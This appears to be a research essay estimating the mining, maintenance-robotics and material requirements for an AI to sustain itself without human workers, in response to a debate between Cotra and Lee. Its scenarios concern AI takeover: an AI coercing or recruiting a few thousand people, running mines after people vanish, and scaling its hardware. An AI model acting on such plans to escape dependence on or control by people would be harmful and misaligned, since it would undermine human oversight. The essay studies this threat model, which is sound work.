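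In iron ore, by contrast, output per worker has recently fallen. Output was 866 million tonnes in 2023–24, according to the Department of Energy, Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Mineral and Petroleum Statistics Digest 2023–24* (2025). It was 864 million a year later, according to the Department of Mines, Petroleum and Exploration's *Statistics Digest reveals Western Australia’s strong resources sector amid market challenges*. Employment grew by about 7 percent between 2023 and 2024. In 2024–25 the industry produced about 13,200 tonnes per full-time-equivalent worker.

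Much of the recent construction replaces pits that are running out of ore. These sustaining projects, as the department calls them, include Rio Tinto's Brockman Syncline 1 and BHP's Minister's North. An AI that wanted a steady supply of ore for decades would have to do this work too, so counting only production workers would understate the labour required. An AI could put off the construction only if it needed little ore or inherited mines with plenty left.

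Falling ore grade matters less for iron than for copper. Iron ore from the Pilbara is more than half iron, so a drop of one percentage point changes little, although deeper pits still produce more waste rock. In South American copper mines, the fall in grade since 2000 has nearly doubled the ore each worker must handle to produce the same amount of copper.

### A mine with 78 driverless trucks

A mine running 78 trucks day and night, the number at Roy Hill, would need between 312 and 390 drivers. Each truck needs a driver for 168 hours a week. On 12-hour shifts with equal time on and off, a driver works 42 hours a week on average, so each truck needs four drivers. Leave, sickness and training raise that to nearly five.

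Longer rosters would reduce the number. Full-time Australian miners who were at work in the week of the 2021 census averaged 63 hours, according to Jobs and Skills Australia's *Miners*. A driver who works two weeks and then has one off averages 56 hours a week, so three drivers could cover a truck, or about 3.5 with leave and sickness. The calculation also assumes that every truck is always running, although some are in the workshop at any time.

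Driverless operation also creates jobs. At 26 trucks per controller, close to the ratio mentioned earlier, the fleet needs three controllers at a time, each assisted by a "builder". We assume it also needs four technicians on every shift to handle the wireless network, sensors and stalled trucks. In the table, each post requires four to five people, as it does for drivers.

| Change | Posts on each shift | People |
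|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers removed | 78 | 312 to 390 |
| Controllers and builders added | 6 | 24 to 30 |
| Technicians added (assumed) | 4 | 16 to 20 |
| Net reduction | 68 | 272 to 340 |

In 2012 the bank UBS estimated that Rio Tinto's iron ore business could cut 600 jobs by automating half of its trucks. Rio was then planning for 150 driverless trucks, which it described as 40 percent of its fleet, so half the fleet would have been about 188 trucks. That is 3.2 jobs cut per truck, close to the 3.5 at the lower end of the table.

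According to Mining Technology, Rio Tinto's iron ore operations in Western Australia now employ more than 17,000 people at 17 mines. That is about 1,000 per mine, though the average probably includes railway and port workers, and the mines vary in size. If the 78-truck mine also has 1,000 workers after automation, it had about 1,300 before, and driverless haulage has cut its workforce by 21 to 25 percent.

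The other 1,000 people still have to come to work. If 22 percent of the original workforce did maintenance, as in American metal mines, that was about 286 people. Most of their work remains after the trucks are automated, because engines, brakes and tyres still wear out. Maintenance would then account for about 29 percent of the remaining 1,000 jobs, or slightly more if the new technicians are counted. The share rises because the drivers have gone, even if the trucks need no more repairs than before.

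Driverless trucks could wear less because they drive more smoothly, or wear more because they work more hours. A 10 percent change in repair work would add or remove fewer than 30 maintenance jobs at the mine. Automating the repairs would have a much greater effect.

### What happens when the workers leave

The number of people who work at a mine after it stops producing is a rough measure of the labour needed just to prevent decay. AUSMASA counted 87 Australian mines in care and maintenance in December 2022, compared with 333 in operation. Companies stop production at such mines mostly because prices are too low, and maintain them so they can restart if prices recover.

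The crews that stay behind when a mine stops vary widely in size. When the pandemic began in March 2020, the Canadian company Cameco stopped its Cigar Lake uranium mine and cut the number of people on site from about 300 to about 35, or 12 percent of the normal workforce. At Cobre Panamá, a large copper mine that had to close after a court ruling in November 2023, First Quantum kept roughly 1,400 of some 7,000 people, or 20 percent.

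Such crews pump out and treat water, inspect the tailings dam, turn idle machines to keep their bearings from seizing, and guard the site. At Cobre Panamá they also had to monitor a large stockpile of copper concentrate, which can heat up by itself. An AI would need only some of this work, since it might ignore pollution and a site without people nearby would need few guards.

Western Australia's nickel industry provides weaker evidence. BHP's decision to suspend its nickel operations affected about 800 operational jobs, according to Mining Technology, although many of the workers moved to other work. By 2025–26, nickel employment in the state had fallen to 3,434 full-time equivalents, the lowest since records began in 2001. That total includes workers at both idle and producing mines, so it is only an upper limit on the number at idle mines.

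If nobody stays at a mine, flooding is usually the most urgent problem underground. At Wheal Jane, a tin mine in Cornwall, the pumps stopped in March 1991. The mine had filled by the end of the year, and in January 1992 tens of millions of litres of acidic water burst into a nearby river. Polkemmet, a Scottish coal mine, flooded in 1984 during the British miners' strike and never reopened.

The speed depends on the size of the mine and the flow of groundwater:

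days to fill = open space ÷ water flowing in per day

A mine with 2 million cubic metres of open tunnels and 100 litres of water flowing in each second would take about 231 days to fill, but its lowest pumps could fail much earlier. If the space below them held 5,000 cubic metres, the water would reach them in about 14 hours, and restarting would then require new pumps. Automatic pumps can prevent this as long as they have power and do not break down, so a few spare pumps could give an AI months to prepare.

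Ground movement and corrosion are less predictable. Soft rock can squeeze a coal mine's tunnels within months, while tunnels in hard rock may stand for decades. Damp and salt damage electrical equipment long before they weaken steel beams. A dry open pit deteriorates much more slowly, and its trucks may need little more than new batteries and fluids after a few months idle. An AI that took over after people disappeared would do best to start in open pits in dry regions such as the Pilbara or northern Chile.

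Companies usually plan their closures, so workers drain the pipes, park the machines safely and empty the furnaces before they go. If everybody left at once, none of this would happen, and the equipment would be in worse condition when it began to decay. A small care-and-maintenance crew can keep a stopped mine from ruin, but the machines there hardly run, whereas a producing mine wears out its equipment far faster.

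### Mining labour worldwide

Estimates of the number of miners worldwide are rough, especially for small-scale mining, where many people work without licences or employers. A widely quoted estimate from the 2010s is about 7 million workers in industrial mining and more than 40 million in small-scale mining. The industrial figure leaves out many contractors and smelter workers, but it is accurate enough to compare the effects of different degrees of automation.

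Automating haul trucks alone would eliminate only a small share of mining jobs. About 24,000 of the world's 28,000 large haul trucks still had drivers in mid-2025, if the 28,000 includes the driverless trucks GlobalData counted. At four to five drivers per truck, automating the rest would eliminate between 97,000 and 121,000 jobs, less than 2 percent of jobs in industrial mining. Counting smaller trucks would raise the number, but most miners do not drive trucks.

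| Assumption | Workers left in industrial mining |
|---|---|
| Every large haul truck is driverless | 6.9 million |
| Every mine cuts its workforce by 21 to 25 percent, as in the 78-truck example | 5.3 to 5.5 million |
| Every mine produces as much per worker as Western Australian iron ore mines | About 1.4 million |

The middle row is probably too optimistic about present technology, because underground and small mines have fewer driving jobs to remove. The last row assumes that the world extracts about 19 billion tonnes of metal ore and coal a year and that each worker produces 13,200 tonnes. It describes an industry that mines only huge, shallow deposits whose ore needs little processing. The gap between 7 million and 1.4 million workers is therefore due more to geology and mine size than to automation.

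But an AI would not need the whole world's output. To produce one million tonnes of copper a year from ore with 0.7 percent copper, mines would have to extract at least 143 million tonnes of ore. At the Western Australian rate, that takes about 11,000 people, not counting most of the extra work in the concentrator. Cobre Panamá produced about 350,000 tonnes of copper in 2022 with some 7,000 people, and at that rate a million tonnes would take about 20,000. Both figures exceed the few thousand people that Cotra thinks an AI might coerce or win over.

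If maintenance workers made up 22 percent of the smaller workforce and 29 percent of the larger one, they would number between 2,400 and 5,800. A mine that automated everything except repairs would therefore still need thousands of mechanics and electricians, not counting the people who make the spare parts.

Western Australian productivity can't be applied to small-scale miners, because their deposits are often too small or scattered for a large mine. Most dig with hand tools or simple machines and produce little ore per person, so they concentrate on minerals that are valuable by weight, such as gold, gemstones, tin and tantalum. An AI could manage without most of their gold and gemstones. Tin and tantalum matter more, since electronics makers use them in solder and capacitors, but industrial mines also produce both.

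## Trials of robots that inspect and repair mining equipment

A mine that has automated its trucks still employs hundreds of mechanics and electricians, and an AI running the mine without people would need robots to do their work. Suppliers have built robots for some of these jobs, and a few of these robots fill fuel tanks or inspect machinery in normal operations. Robots that replace worn parts still work alongside a crew, and people do nearly all repairs after unexpected breakdowns.

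### How maintenance jobs differ

A conveyor belt needs most kinds of maintenance. An inspector walks along it looking for rollers that squeal or run hot. Someone then diagnoses the fault, since a hot roller may have a failed bearing or just a build-up of dirt. Workers wash off the dirt and grease the drive bearings. When a roller wears out, a crew lifts the belt and replaces the roller. If the belt tears and wraps around the frame, the crew has to work out what to cut and lift, and in what order.

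Maintenance jobs get harder for a robot in roughly this order: inspection, diagnosis, cleaning, refuelling, planned replacement of parts, and repair after a breakdown. An inspection robot only has to get close enough to take a measurement, and it can repeat a bad one. Diagnosis requires judgement but no physical work, so it may be easier for an AI than its place in the list suggests. Cleaning requires contact with the machine, but the movements can be clumsy. Refuelling takes more precision, though the fuel port is in the same place on every truck of a given model. In a planned replacement, the parts are heavy and wear has changed their shape, but the crew knows roughly what it will find and has the spares ready. After a breakdown, the crew may have neither the spares nor a rough idea of what it will find.

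### Inspection and diagnosis

Walking robots handle the ground at many mines better than wheeled ones do. According to Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the four-legged robot Spot, all the wheeled robots that LKAB had used in its Swedish mine suffered critical failures among the stones, mud and water. LKAB began testing a remote-controlled Spot there in 2020. Mining Technology reports that a Swiss four-legged robot called ANYmal photographs gauges and records heat and sound from conveyors, machine rooms and mills at Vale's Cauê iron ore mine in Brazil. People first have to lead the robot around the plant to teach it where to go and what to inspect, according to Robotics & Automation News (2021).

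Adoption is still at an early stage. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Robot dog ANYmal gains momentum* reports that 200 of these robots are in use, including at oil companies and steel plants. In July 2026 Mariana Minerals, which calls its approach to mining "software first", was only about to deploy Spot at its Copper One mine in Utah. International Mining's *Mariana Minerals set to add Boston Dynamics’ Spot robot to sensor-based arsenal* (2026) quotes the company's head of autonomy as saying that operators spend quite a bit of time walking the plant to inspect it. Most other mining companies probably still inspect on foot too, since even one that puts software first does.

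Dwyka Mining Services, which uses Spot robots in African mines, told Mining Technology that near-vertical ladders, deep mud and large pools of water still cause the robots problems. Short battery life and poor wireless coverage underground also restrict them. A mine could avoid some of these limits with ramps, charging points and fixed sensors. The Australian company Vayeron sells a conveyor roller with a built-in sensor that signals when the roller is failing, so no robot has to inspect it.

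A robot also has to interpret what it measures. *ROSI*, a paper about a tracked robot for inspecting conveyors, reports an accuracy above 90 percent in detecting dirt, failed rollers and faulty bearings in recordings from Vale's conveyors. When few rollers are faulty, most of those flagged can still be good. Suppose a conveyor has 10,000 rollers, 100 of them are failing, and the software classifies 90 percent of both good and bad rollers correctly. It finds 90 of the failing rollers but also flags 990 good ones, so only about 8 percent of the flagged rollers need replacing. If the robot inspects the flagged rollers again and its errors are independent, 45 percent of those flagged twice would need replacing. A mining company can send a mechanic to check these rollers. An unattended mine could keep inspecting them or do the extra work of replacing some good ones.

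### Refuelling, greasing and cleaning

Refuelling is the best example of a maintenance job that a robot has taken over. Roy Hill began testing a refuelling robot in its pit in 2016. Scott Automation's *Autonomous truck refueling* quotes an interview in which Roy Hill's chief executive described the steps. The truck drives up to a sea container, and a robot opens the container's door, undoes the fuel cap, connects the hose and fills the tank. Scott told International Mining that its system, Robofuel, passed its acceptance tests at a Pilbara site in late 2019 and then went into regular use with driverless trucks. International Mining's *Autonomous refuelling solution for mining trucks from Universal Field Robots* later described Robofuel as in use at several sites.

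Ordinary fuel stations need at least one person at all times, and a truck can spend up to an hour a day travelling to one. An unstaffed station can be placed inside the pit, which saves much of that trip. Universal Field Robots, an Australian competitor, says its robot can fill a truck in about five minutes, compared with up to 30 minutes by hand. Much of this difference may come from the pump. At 300 US gallons a minute, the top speed Scott quotes for its system, a pump can deliver about 5,700 litres in five minutes, whether a robot or a person connects the hose.

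Another supplier, Rotec Engineering, made the robot's job easier by changing the truck. *The Industrial Refueling Robot Pitstop* describes a special fuel port that the robot's nozzle attaches to within seconds. The port is mounted on the truck in a case that keeps out dirt. An AI that controlled a whole mine could adapt many other machines in the same way. Greasing needs even less skill from a robot, because many large machines have a pump that feeds grease from a tank to the bearings. Somebody still has to refill the tank and clear blocked pipes.

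Driverless trucks have made cleaning more urgent at some mines. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, solar panels power the towers that keep the trucks connected. The head of Solar Energy Robotics told S&P Global (2023) that BHP used to send highly qualified staff to clean the panels every two or three days with a bucket of water and a broom. The trucks had to make way for them, which cut production. Solar Energy Robotics' machines now clean the panels. By 2012, ABB and Vale had also developed a robot to wash haul trucks, a job that can take up to five hours by hand, according to ABB's *Robotic success story in mining*.

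### Replacing worn parts

Grinding mills are lined with heavy plates that protect the shell from the ore and steel balls tumbling inside. When the plates wear out, the plant stops the mill, and a crew knocks the bolts inwards, clears the debris, removes the old plates and fits new ones. Relining takes up 2 to 5 percent of a mill's year, according to *Mill relining automation* (2024), a paper about machines from the Australian company Russell Mineral Equipment (RME). With two or three relines a year, that is 58 to 219 hours each.

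Traditionally, part of the crew works inside the mill, beneath suspended plates that can weigh several tonnes. RME's newer machines let the crew stay outside. RME reports in AusIMM's *Automation moves mill reline crews out of harm’s way* (2024) that automating just the removal of the old plates at a large copper concentrator in Indonesia cut the replacement time by 29 percent and the crew by 32 percent. If the smaller crew worked the whole of the shorter time, total labour hours fell by 52 percent. The mine as a whole saved less labour because the spare workers moved to other jobs during the shutdown. Freeport, which runs the site, also says in InvestMETS's *Freeport says RME ‘engineering the risk’ out of vital maintenance task* that the crew is now largely out of the mill.

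By 2024, mines had completed more than 30 relines using some of RME's automated equipment, a short record for a job that varies so much. Brander, Bohorquez and Gwynn-Jones write in *Automated Mill Relining* that every mill, set of plates and plant layout is different, so RME has to tailor the system to each site. All three work for RME, which has an interest in presenting its automation as practical, so their account of the difficulties is more convincing than their optimism about the future.

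MIRS, the Chilean company behind the furnace robot at Chuquicamata, has automated the work on the outside of the mill. Its robot removes nuts and bolts, cleans the threads and tightens the new bolts. According to a company statement published by Mediabanco, the robot completed a reline at Codelco's El Teniente mine and shortened the work by up to 20 percent. Canadian Mining Journal's *AUTOMATION* reports that MIRS had earlier promised to cut a 100-hour stoppage to 60 hours. That plan included a second robot inside the mill, so the El Teniente result does not show whether MIRS can meet the 60-hour target.

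Conveyor rollers are lighter, at 20 to 50 kilograms each, and crews replace far more of them. An average iron ore port changes over 10,000 a year, according to Engineering News' *Spidler®*, or about 27 a day. The Australian company Sandpit Innovation built the Spidler to replace them. It travels along a gantry above the conveyor, lifts the belt while it is running and swaps the roller with a robot arm. Sandpit tested it at Port Hedland with an operator within 100 metres, according to Mining Monthly. Safe to Work's *A new era for conveyor safety* reported in 2019 that the company expected the machine to reach 90 to 95 percent of the belt's length. If rollers wear out evenly along the belt, people at such a port would still change 500 to 1,000 a year, plus any others too badly damaged for the robot.

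Vale chose a much simpler solution for the rollers on the underside of its belts. It describes a trolley with a lifting mechanism that brings the new roller into position and carries away the old one. A worker still replaces the roller, in eight steps, but with less lifting. This may well give a mining company most of the safety benefit of a robot for a small part of the price.

Tyres are a harder case because the largest ones stand about four metres high and weigh around five tonnes. Campbell's 2016 patent application, *Robotic Tyre Changing Apparatus and Associated Hardware and Methods*, describes a machine that grips the tyre while two robots work on the wheel. *Haul Truck Wheel Changer*, an undated product listing, offers a remote-controlled machine but names no mine and gives no results. Removing a wheel also changes how the truck's weight rests on its supports. WorkSafe WA's *Reportable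 incidents* describes a haul truck that crushed one hydraulic jack and knocked over another after workers removed several tyres. There were no injuries because nobody was under the truck.

| Job | Site | Effect on time | Work left for people | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuelling | Several mines, some in the Pilbara | 5 minutes instead of up to 30, by a supplier's estimate | Fuel deliveries, robot repairs | Routine |
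| Cleaning solar panels | Jimblebar, Australia | Not published | Robot repairs | Routine |
| Removing mill linings | Freeport, Indonesia | 29% less | Operating the machines, work outside the mill | Close to routine by 2024 |
| Unbolting mill linings | El Teniente, Chile | Up to 20% less | Work inside the mill | One reline reported |
| Changing conveyor rollers | Port Hedland, Australia | Belt need not stop | Supervision, damaged rollers | Tests |
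| Changing tyres | None named | Not published | Remote control | On offer |
| Clearing furnace channels | Olympic Dam, Australia | Not published | Supervision | Trial in July 2026 |

The suppliers publish time savings but not success rates, which would matter more to an unattended mine.

The furnace robot at Olympic Dam has progressed since the laboratory work that Hill and colleagues described in 2025. It uses cameras and laser scanners to find solid deposits around the channels that carry molten metal, then removes the deposits with a burning lance. International Mining's *BHP robotic arm thermal lancing solution recognised at GRX awards* (2026) reports that BHP is still testing the robot but already sees signs of shorter maintenance shutdowns.

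### Repairs nobody planned

A planned replacement can turn into an unplanned repair halfway through. In September 2017, contractors at BHP's Whaleback mine were replacing a large bearing and the tracks of an excavator. As the undercarriage moved onto the new tracks, the left one slipped out of line. Three contractors stayed to deal with it, and a metal shard struck one of them in the neck, according to WorkSafe WA's *BHP fined after worker seriously injured*. A robot programmed only for the normal sequence would have had to stop at that point, leaving the excavator partly disassembled.

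QUT, an Australian university, ran a feasibility study on automated maintenance in 2019 and 2020. *Robotic Manipulation for Automated Maintenance*, which describes the study, says that few researchers had yet applied robot arms to maintenance and that people still had to deal with vehicle breakdowns. The university's robotics group had recently won an Amazon competition in which robots picked assorted goods out of bins. Repairs also involve picking up unfamiliar objects, but objects in a warehouse are loose, clean and fairly light.

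A seized bolt shows the difference. The force needed at the end of a wrench is

force = torque ÷ length of the wrench

If a bolt takes 1,000 newton-metres of torque to loosen, a one-metre wrench needs a force of 1,000 newtons, about the weight of 100 kilograms. A 70-kilogram robot could not move the bolt even by hanging its entire weight on the wrench. It could succeed with a two-metre bar or a hydraulic wrench, so the strength of its hands does not determine whether it can loosen the bolt.

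It is harder to give a robot judgement. A mechanic loosening a stuck bolt has to feel whether the thread is starting to turn or the bolt is about to snap, and then choose between more force, oil, heat and a cutting torch. Each failed attempt also changes the job, because a wrench that slips rounds off the bolt's head and a snapped bolt has to be drilled out, whereas researchers in a laboratory can usually put the object back and try again. At a mine, dust also covers the cameras, grease makes the tools slip, and the part may be hot or under tension.

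### General-purpose robots

A general-purpose robot could in principle do all these jobs with ordinary tools. The longest records of such robots at work come from factories. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW car plant in over 1,250 hours of operation, or about one part every 50 seconds. The most frequent hardware failures were in the forearm, where motors and wiring share a small space. The record is good evidence that the robots can work for long periods, but they repeated one task with parts of known shape, so it is weak evidence about whether they could do repairs.

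Robots have also begun to cope with unfamiliar objects. Physical Intelligence, another American company, reported in the same month that letting robots learn from their own mistakes had roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The method could be valuable for repairs, where a robot needs to recover when something goes wrong. But folding clothes takes almost no force and mistakes do no harm, unlike in many repairs to mining equipment.

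Robots are also getting stronger. Boston Dynamics says the version of its humanoid robot Atlas that it announced in January 2026 can lift 50 kilograms. That is enough for the heaviest conveyor rollers but not for a large drill bit. The bits on driverless drills in Chile weighed 80 kilograms, according to International Mining's *Australia’s UFR pitches robotic drill bit change solution for automated blasthole drills* (2020). Two robots could share the load, or a small crane could carry it.

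Robot makers expect rapid growth. Executives at the Shanghai company Agibot call 2026 the first year of large-scale commercial use in China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). This is a manufacturer's view of its own market, and sales figures are not evidence that a robot can repair a pump. Spot and ANYmal are general-purpose robots in the limited sense that their makers sell the same models to several industries, but at mines they mostly carry sensors rather than repair tools.

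### Poor control or poor bodies

In their published conversation, Cotra and Lee agree that humanoids are not yet very useful but disagree about why. Cotra thinks the larger problem is control, which she calls "bad brains", and compares it with self-driving cars, where she thinks software was also the main obstacle. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks the hardware is also inadequate. He notes that the human hand has many touch sensors and moves precisely, and that today's robots have short battery life and need frequent repairs.

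Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, supports Lee's point by citing the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that robots lack the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so software has little data from which to learn the skill. One reply is that robots need not copy the hand. Self-driving cars use laser scanners and radar to make up for having weaker vision than people, and a robot hand might combine pressure and infrared sensors.

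Having a skilled person operate the robot remotely can separate the two explanations. If the person can do the repair with the robot's arms and sensors, the problem is the control software, not the body. Mines already provide some evidence of this kind. Remote operators use Brokk's machines to tear the worn brick lining out of converters, and relining machines place plates far too heavy for a person to lift. Control is therefore the main obstacle to automating some heavy jobs, although the machines that do them are purpose-built and not humanoid.

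At the Chuquicamata furnace, the robot was instead limited by its hardware. In *Advances in Robotic Tapping and Plugging of Non-Ferrous Smelting Furnaces*, Madariaga, Arevalo and colleagues describe an arm that could reach 2.7 metres and carry 210 kilograms, in a protective suit of aluminium-coated Kevlar. The clogged furnace eventually needed longer lances, which the arm could not have handled even with better software.

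Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with crude hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. The special fuel port on Rotec's trucks is a small example of such a modification. But people would have to modify each machine, and bigger knobs would not help a robot remove a bolt that has rusted in place.

Robots also break down, and without people other robots would have to repair them. If a robot works for a certain time between failures, the share of the fleet's working time left for other jobs is

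useful share = 1 − (robot hours per repair ÷ working hours between failures)

Lee imagines a robot that works around the clock and fails after a week, or 168 hours, because a motor in its elbow wears out. If each repair takes eight hours of robot labor, the fleet can still spend 95 percent of its time on mine work. If each takes 100 hours, that share falls to 40 percent, and at 168 hours the robots do nothing but repair each other. Weekly breakdowns might ruin a company's business case but still be tolerable for an AI, as long as repairs are quick and spare parts do not run out.

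Lee accepts that an AI could manage with robots that fail every week if it needed only a thousand of them, but he expects it to need tens of millions. Ten million such robots would have about 17 breakdowns a second, and each breakdown could require a new motor or gearbox. Factories would have to make these parts, and the factories' machines would need maintenance too.

### Too difficult or too expensive

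Mechanics may still do a job because no machine can do it, or because a specialized machine would never pay for itself. Robots are most profitable when they repeat nearly the same movement many times. In *More robots for better mining*, Sterling, who runs Universal Field Robots, explains that saving a few seconds on an action soon adds up if the robot performs it 200 times a day. But many repairs are needed only a few times a year. A machine that costs $2 million to develop and saves $500 per job has to do 4,000 jobs to break even. The rollers at Port Hedland might provide that many in months, but a repair needed ten times a year would take 400 years to reach that number.

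The two explanations predict different outcomes once robots that can handle ordinary factory work become cheap. If cost is the main obstacle, mines could spread the price of one robot over hundreds of different repairs. Within a few years, they would automate many unrelated jobs, including rare ones, and employ far fewer mechanics. If difficulty is the main obstacle, the robots would take over inspections and simple replacements, but mechanics would still handle seized bolts and misaligned tracks, even if the robots were free.

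The evidence suggests that people still do the simpler jobs because of cost. BHP's staff washed solar panels with a broom, which a machine could surely have done. Operators at Copper One still inspected the plant on foot in 2026, six years after LKAB began testing Spot. Vale's roller trolley also suggests that a better hand tool can be a better investment than a robot.

Mill relining is stronger evidence that some jobs are difficult to automate. It happens only two or three times a year, but each hour that a large copper mill is stopped costs between $80,000 and $200,000 in lost production, according to *Mill relining automation*. Saving 20 hours on each of three relines would be worth $4.8 million to $12 million a year. Despite that incentive and decades of work on relining machines, a crew still takes part in the job.

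Jobs that are done rarely are also harder to automate. RME's engineers get only two or three chances a year at each site to test a change, and some plants have to use up their old plates before they can fit ones that suit the machines. At Chuquicamata, workers opened the furnace 35 to 45 times a day, so engineers could see the result of a change within hours. A general-purpose robot could gain practice faster if every copy learned from the repairs of all the others. A thousand sites with three relines a year each would supply 3,000 examples a year.

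An AI that did not need a profit could ignore the cost of a specialised machine, but designing and building the machine would still take labour. A robot that could change a roller and then repair an unfamiliar pump, without a team of engineers preparing each job, would help it most. Forecasts of when AI could do without people depend heavily on how soon such robots arrive.

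## Material accounts of how much mining an AI would need

The number of robots an AI would need at its mines depends on how much metal it uses. Scrap could supply a fixed AI population for a long time, but one that doubled its hardware every year would use up even the copper in the world's existing wiring within about eight years.

### What a megawatt of computing contains

Engineers measure a data centre by the electricity it can draw, so material accounts usually give tonnes per megawatt. Most of the weight is in the building. A 10-megawatt data centre contains 5,000 to 10,000 cubic metres of concrete and 500 to 1,000 tonnes of structural steel, according to *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025). An executive at a data-centre company, quoted in Data Centre Magazine (2025), gives a higher figure for steel of 4,000 tonnes for 30 megawatts.

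Most of the other metal is in the power and cooling equipment. Allgood and Hulak (2025), in *Metals at scale for AI at scale*, estimate that a data centre contains 60 to 75 tonnes of minerals per megawatt, mainly outside the servers. That total must leave out much of the structural steel, which alone can weigh more than 75 tonnes per megawatt.

Estimates of the copper needed for data centres range from 4.2 tonnes per megawatt, a figure from the bank Macquarie that S&P Global (2024) reports, to 66 tonnes, which Tom's Hardware's *Why copper markets are feeling the pinch* attributes to the equipment maker Schneider Electric. Macquarie assumed that optical fibre would replace many copper data cables, whereas Schneider included refits over the life of the site. Counting power connections also raises the figure. According to Allgood and Hulak, Microsoft's Chicago data centre has about 12 tonnes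 per megawatt inside the facility and 26 with its power connections.

S&P Global estimates that a typical AI training centre contains 39 tonnes of copper, partly because operators install backup power equipment. Cryptocurrency centres do without this equipment and contain 21 tonnes. An AI that could tolerate occasional outages might also save copper by omitting backups.

AI chips add small amounts of many elements to the materials needed. Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025), in *From FLOPs to Footprints*, found 32 elements in an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI processor. Copper, iron, tin, silicon and nickel made up most of its mass.

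| Material | Tonnes per megawatt | Data centres' share of world demand around 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1,200 to 2,400 | Up to 0.2% |
| Structural steel | 50 to 133 | Up to 0.2% |
| Aluminium | 18 to 30 | About 1% |
| Copper | 12 to 47 | 2% |
| Silicon | 2.5 to 3.8 | 2% |
| Rare earths | Up to 0.6 | 3% |
| Gallium | About 0.003 | About 10% |
| Tantalum | About 0.0006 | Under 1% |

The shares for copper, silicon and rare earths are International Energy Agency (IEA) figures cited in The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*. They compare demand in 2030 with the world total in 2024. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) puts the gallium share at up to 10 percent of today's supply. The other shares, and the tonnages from the silicon row down, are rough calculations that assume 20 to 30 gigawatts of new data centres a year. The tantalum row assumes 2,000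 ordinary servers per megawatt, each containing the 0.3 grams of tantalum that *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites. Data on AI servers are scarce.

All of these shares are uncertain. Van de Graaf (2025) notes in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* that the highest published forecast of data-centre demand for 2030 is nearly seven times the lowest. The IEA expects data centres to use 512,000 tonnes of copper in 2030, but S&P Global estimates that they already used 1.1 million tonnes in 2025, or 4 percent of world demand.

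A data centre also needs power stations and power lines. Wood Mackenzie's *Data centre metals demand isn’t an asset story. It’s a grid story* (2026) estimates that including them raises the total metal to three or four times what is inside the facility. At that ratio, the 12 to 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt inside the facility becomes 36 to 156 tonnes. The calculations below use 100 tonnes of copper, 100 of aluminium and 500 of steel per megawatt.

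### A fixed population and a doubling one

Suppose an AI population runs on 10 gigawatts of data centres, about a fifteenth of the 151 gigawatts that S&P Global counts worldwide for 2025. The data centres and their power supply would contain one million tonnes of copper.

If the population stays the same size and the copper parts last 20 years on average, parts containing 50,000 tonnes of copper wear out each year. S&P Global puts today's recovery rate for copper in discarded products at 50 percent. At that rate, the AI would get 25,000 tonnes back each year and need another 25,000 from elsewhere. A stock equal to one month of the world's present copper supply, held in warehouses and factories, would cover that shortfall for 93 years.

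If the population doubles every year instead, it needs one million tonnes of copper in the first year, two million in the second and four million in the third. Ignoring replacements, the time until a supply runs out is

years = log₂(1 + supply ÷ amount in the first 10 gigawatts)

The table applies both cases to each material. For bulk metals, it assumes robots could recover half of the metal now in use worldwide. S&P Global puts copper in use at more than 450 million tonnes, and rough estimates for aluminium and steel are 1.1 billion and 30 billion tonnes. For silicon, rare earths and gallium, it assumes that parts last five years, nobody recycles them and stocks equal one month of world output.

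| Material | Supply counted | Lasts a fixed population | Lasts a doubling population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | Half of the metal in use | Over 1,000 years | 11.6 years |
| Aluminium | Half of the metal in use | Over 1,000 years | 9.1 years |
| Copper | Half of the metal in use | Over 1,000 years | 7.8 years |
| Copper | One month of output | 93 years | 1.7 years |
| Silicon | One month of output | 51 years | 3.5 years |
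| Rare earths | One month of output | 28 years | 2.7 years |
| Gallium | One month of output | 8 years | 1.4 years |

The stock estimates are crude, but errors in them hardly affect the last column. If robots recovered all the copper in use instead of half, the doubling population would gain only one year. A supply ten times as large would last 3.3 years longer. But for the fixed population, twice the supply lasts twice as long, so the size of the gallium stock matters a great deal.

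An AI population of fixed size could also take parts from other data centres. If people disappeared, 141 gigawatts of computing would sit idle. The population would use 2 gigawatts a year to replace a fifth of its hardware, so the idle machines would last more than 20 years even if only a third were suitable. It might need no new chips in that time, although capacitors and stored data deteriorate with age. A population that kept doubling would use all 141 gigawatts in less than four years.

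Unlike the other bulk materials, concrete cannot be melted down and recast, and bagged cement spoils within months if it gets damp. An AI population of fixed size could move its servers into empty warehouses, but a growing one would need quarries and cement kilns early on. Limestone, sand and gravel are common and easy to dig, however.

Opening a mine usually takes 15 to 20 years, so the doubling population would have to start long before its scrap ran out. Even if it skipped permits and financing, which take up part of that time, it would have to do the rest of the work in well under eight years and then keep doubling its output.

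### High-purity quartz

Refineries can use copper from scrap. Some other materials have to be so pure that only a few deposits or plants can provide them, and the usual example is quartz from Spruce Pine, North Carolina.

Cotra describes robots mining semiconductor-grade quartz and making wafers with it. In practice, the silicon in wafers comes from different rocks, ordinary forms of silica such as quartzite, which are abundant according to *Silicon* (Schnebele, 2026). Furnaces turn the silica into silicon metal, and chemical plants purify the metal into polysilicon. A wafer maker melts the polysilicon in a crucible, dips in a small seed crystal and slowly pulls it up, so that the silicon solidifies on it as a single large crystal. Saws then cut the crystal into wafers.

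The crucible needs the special quartz because the molten silicon dissolves a little of its inner wall, so impurities in the quartz get into the crystal and can ruin the chips. *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026) defines high-purity quartz as having less than 100 parts per million of impurities, and some products have less than 10. Crucibles last 300 to 400 hours, according to the venture capital firm Konvoy, so a furnace that ran all year would use 22 to 29 of them.

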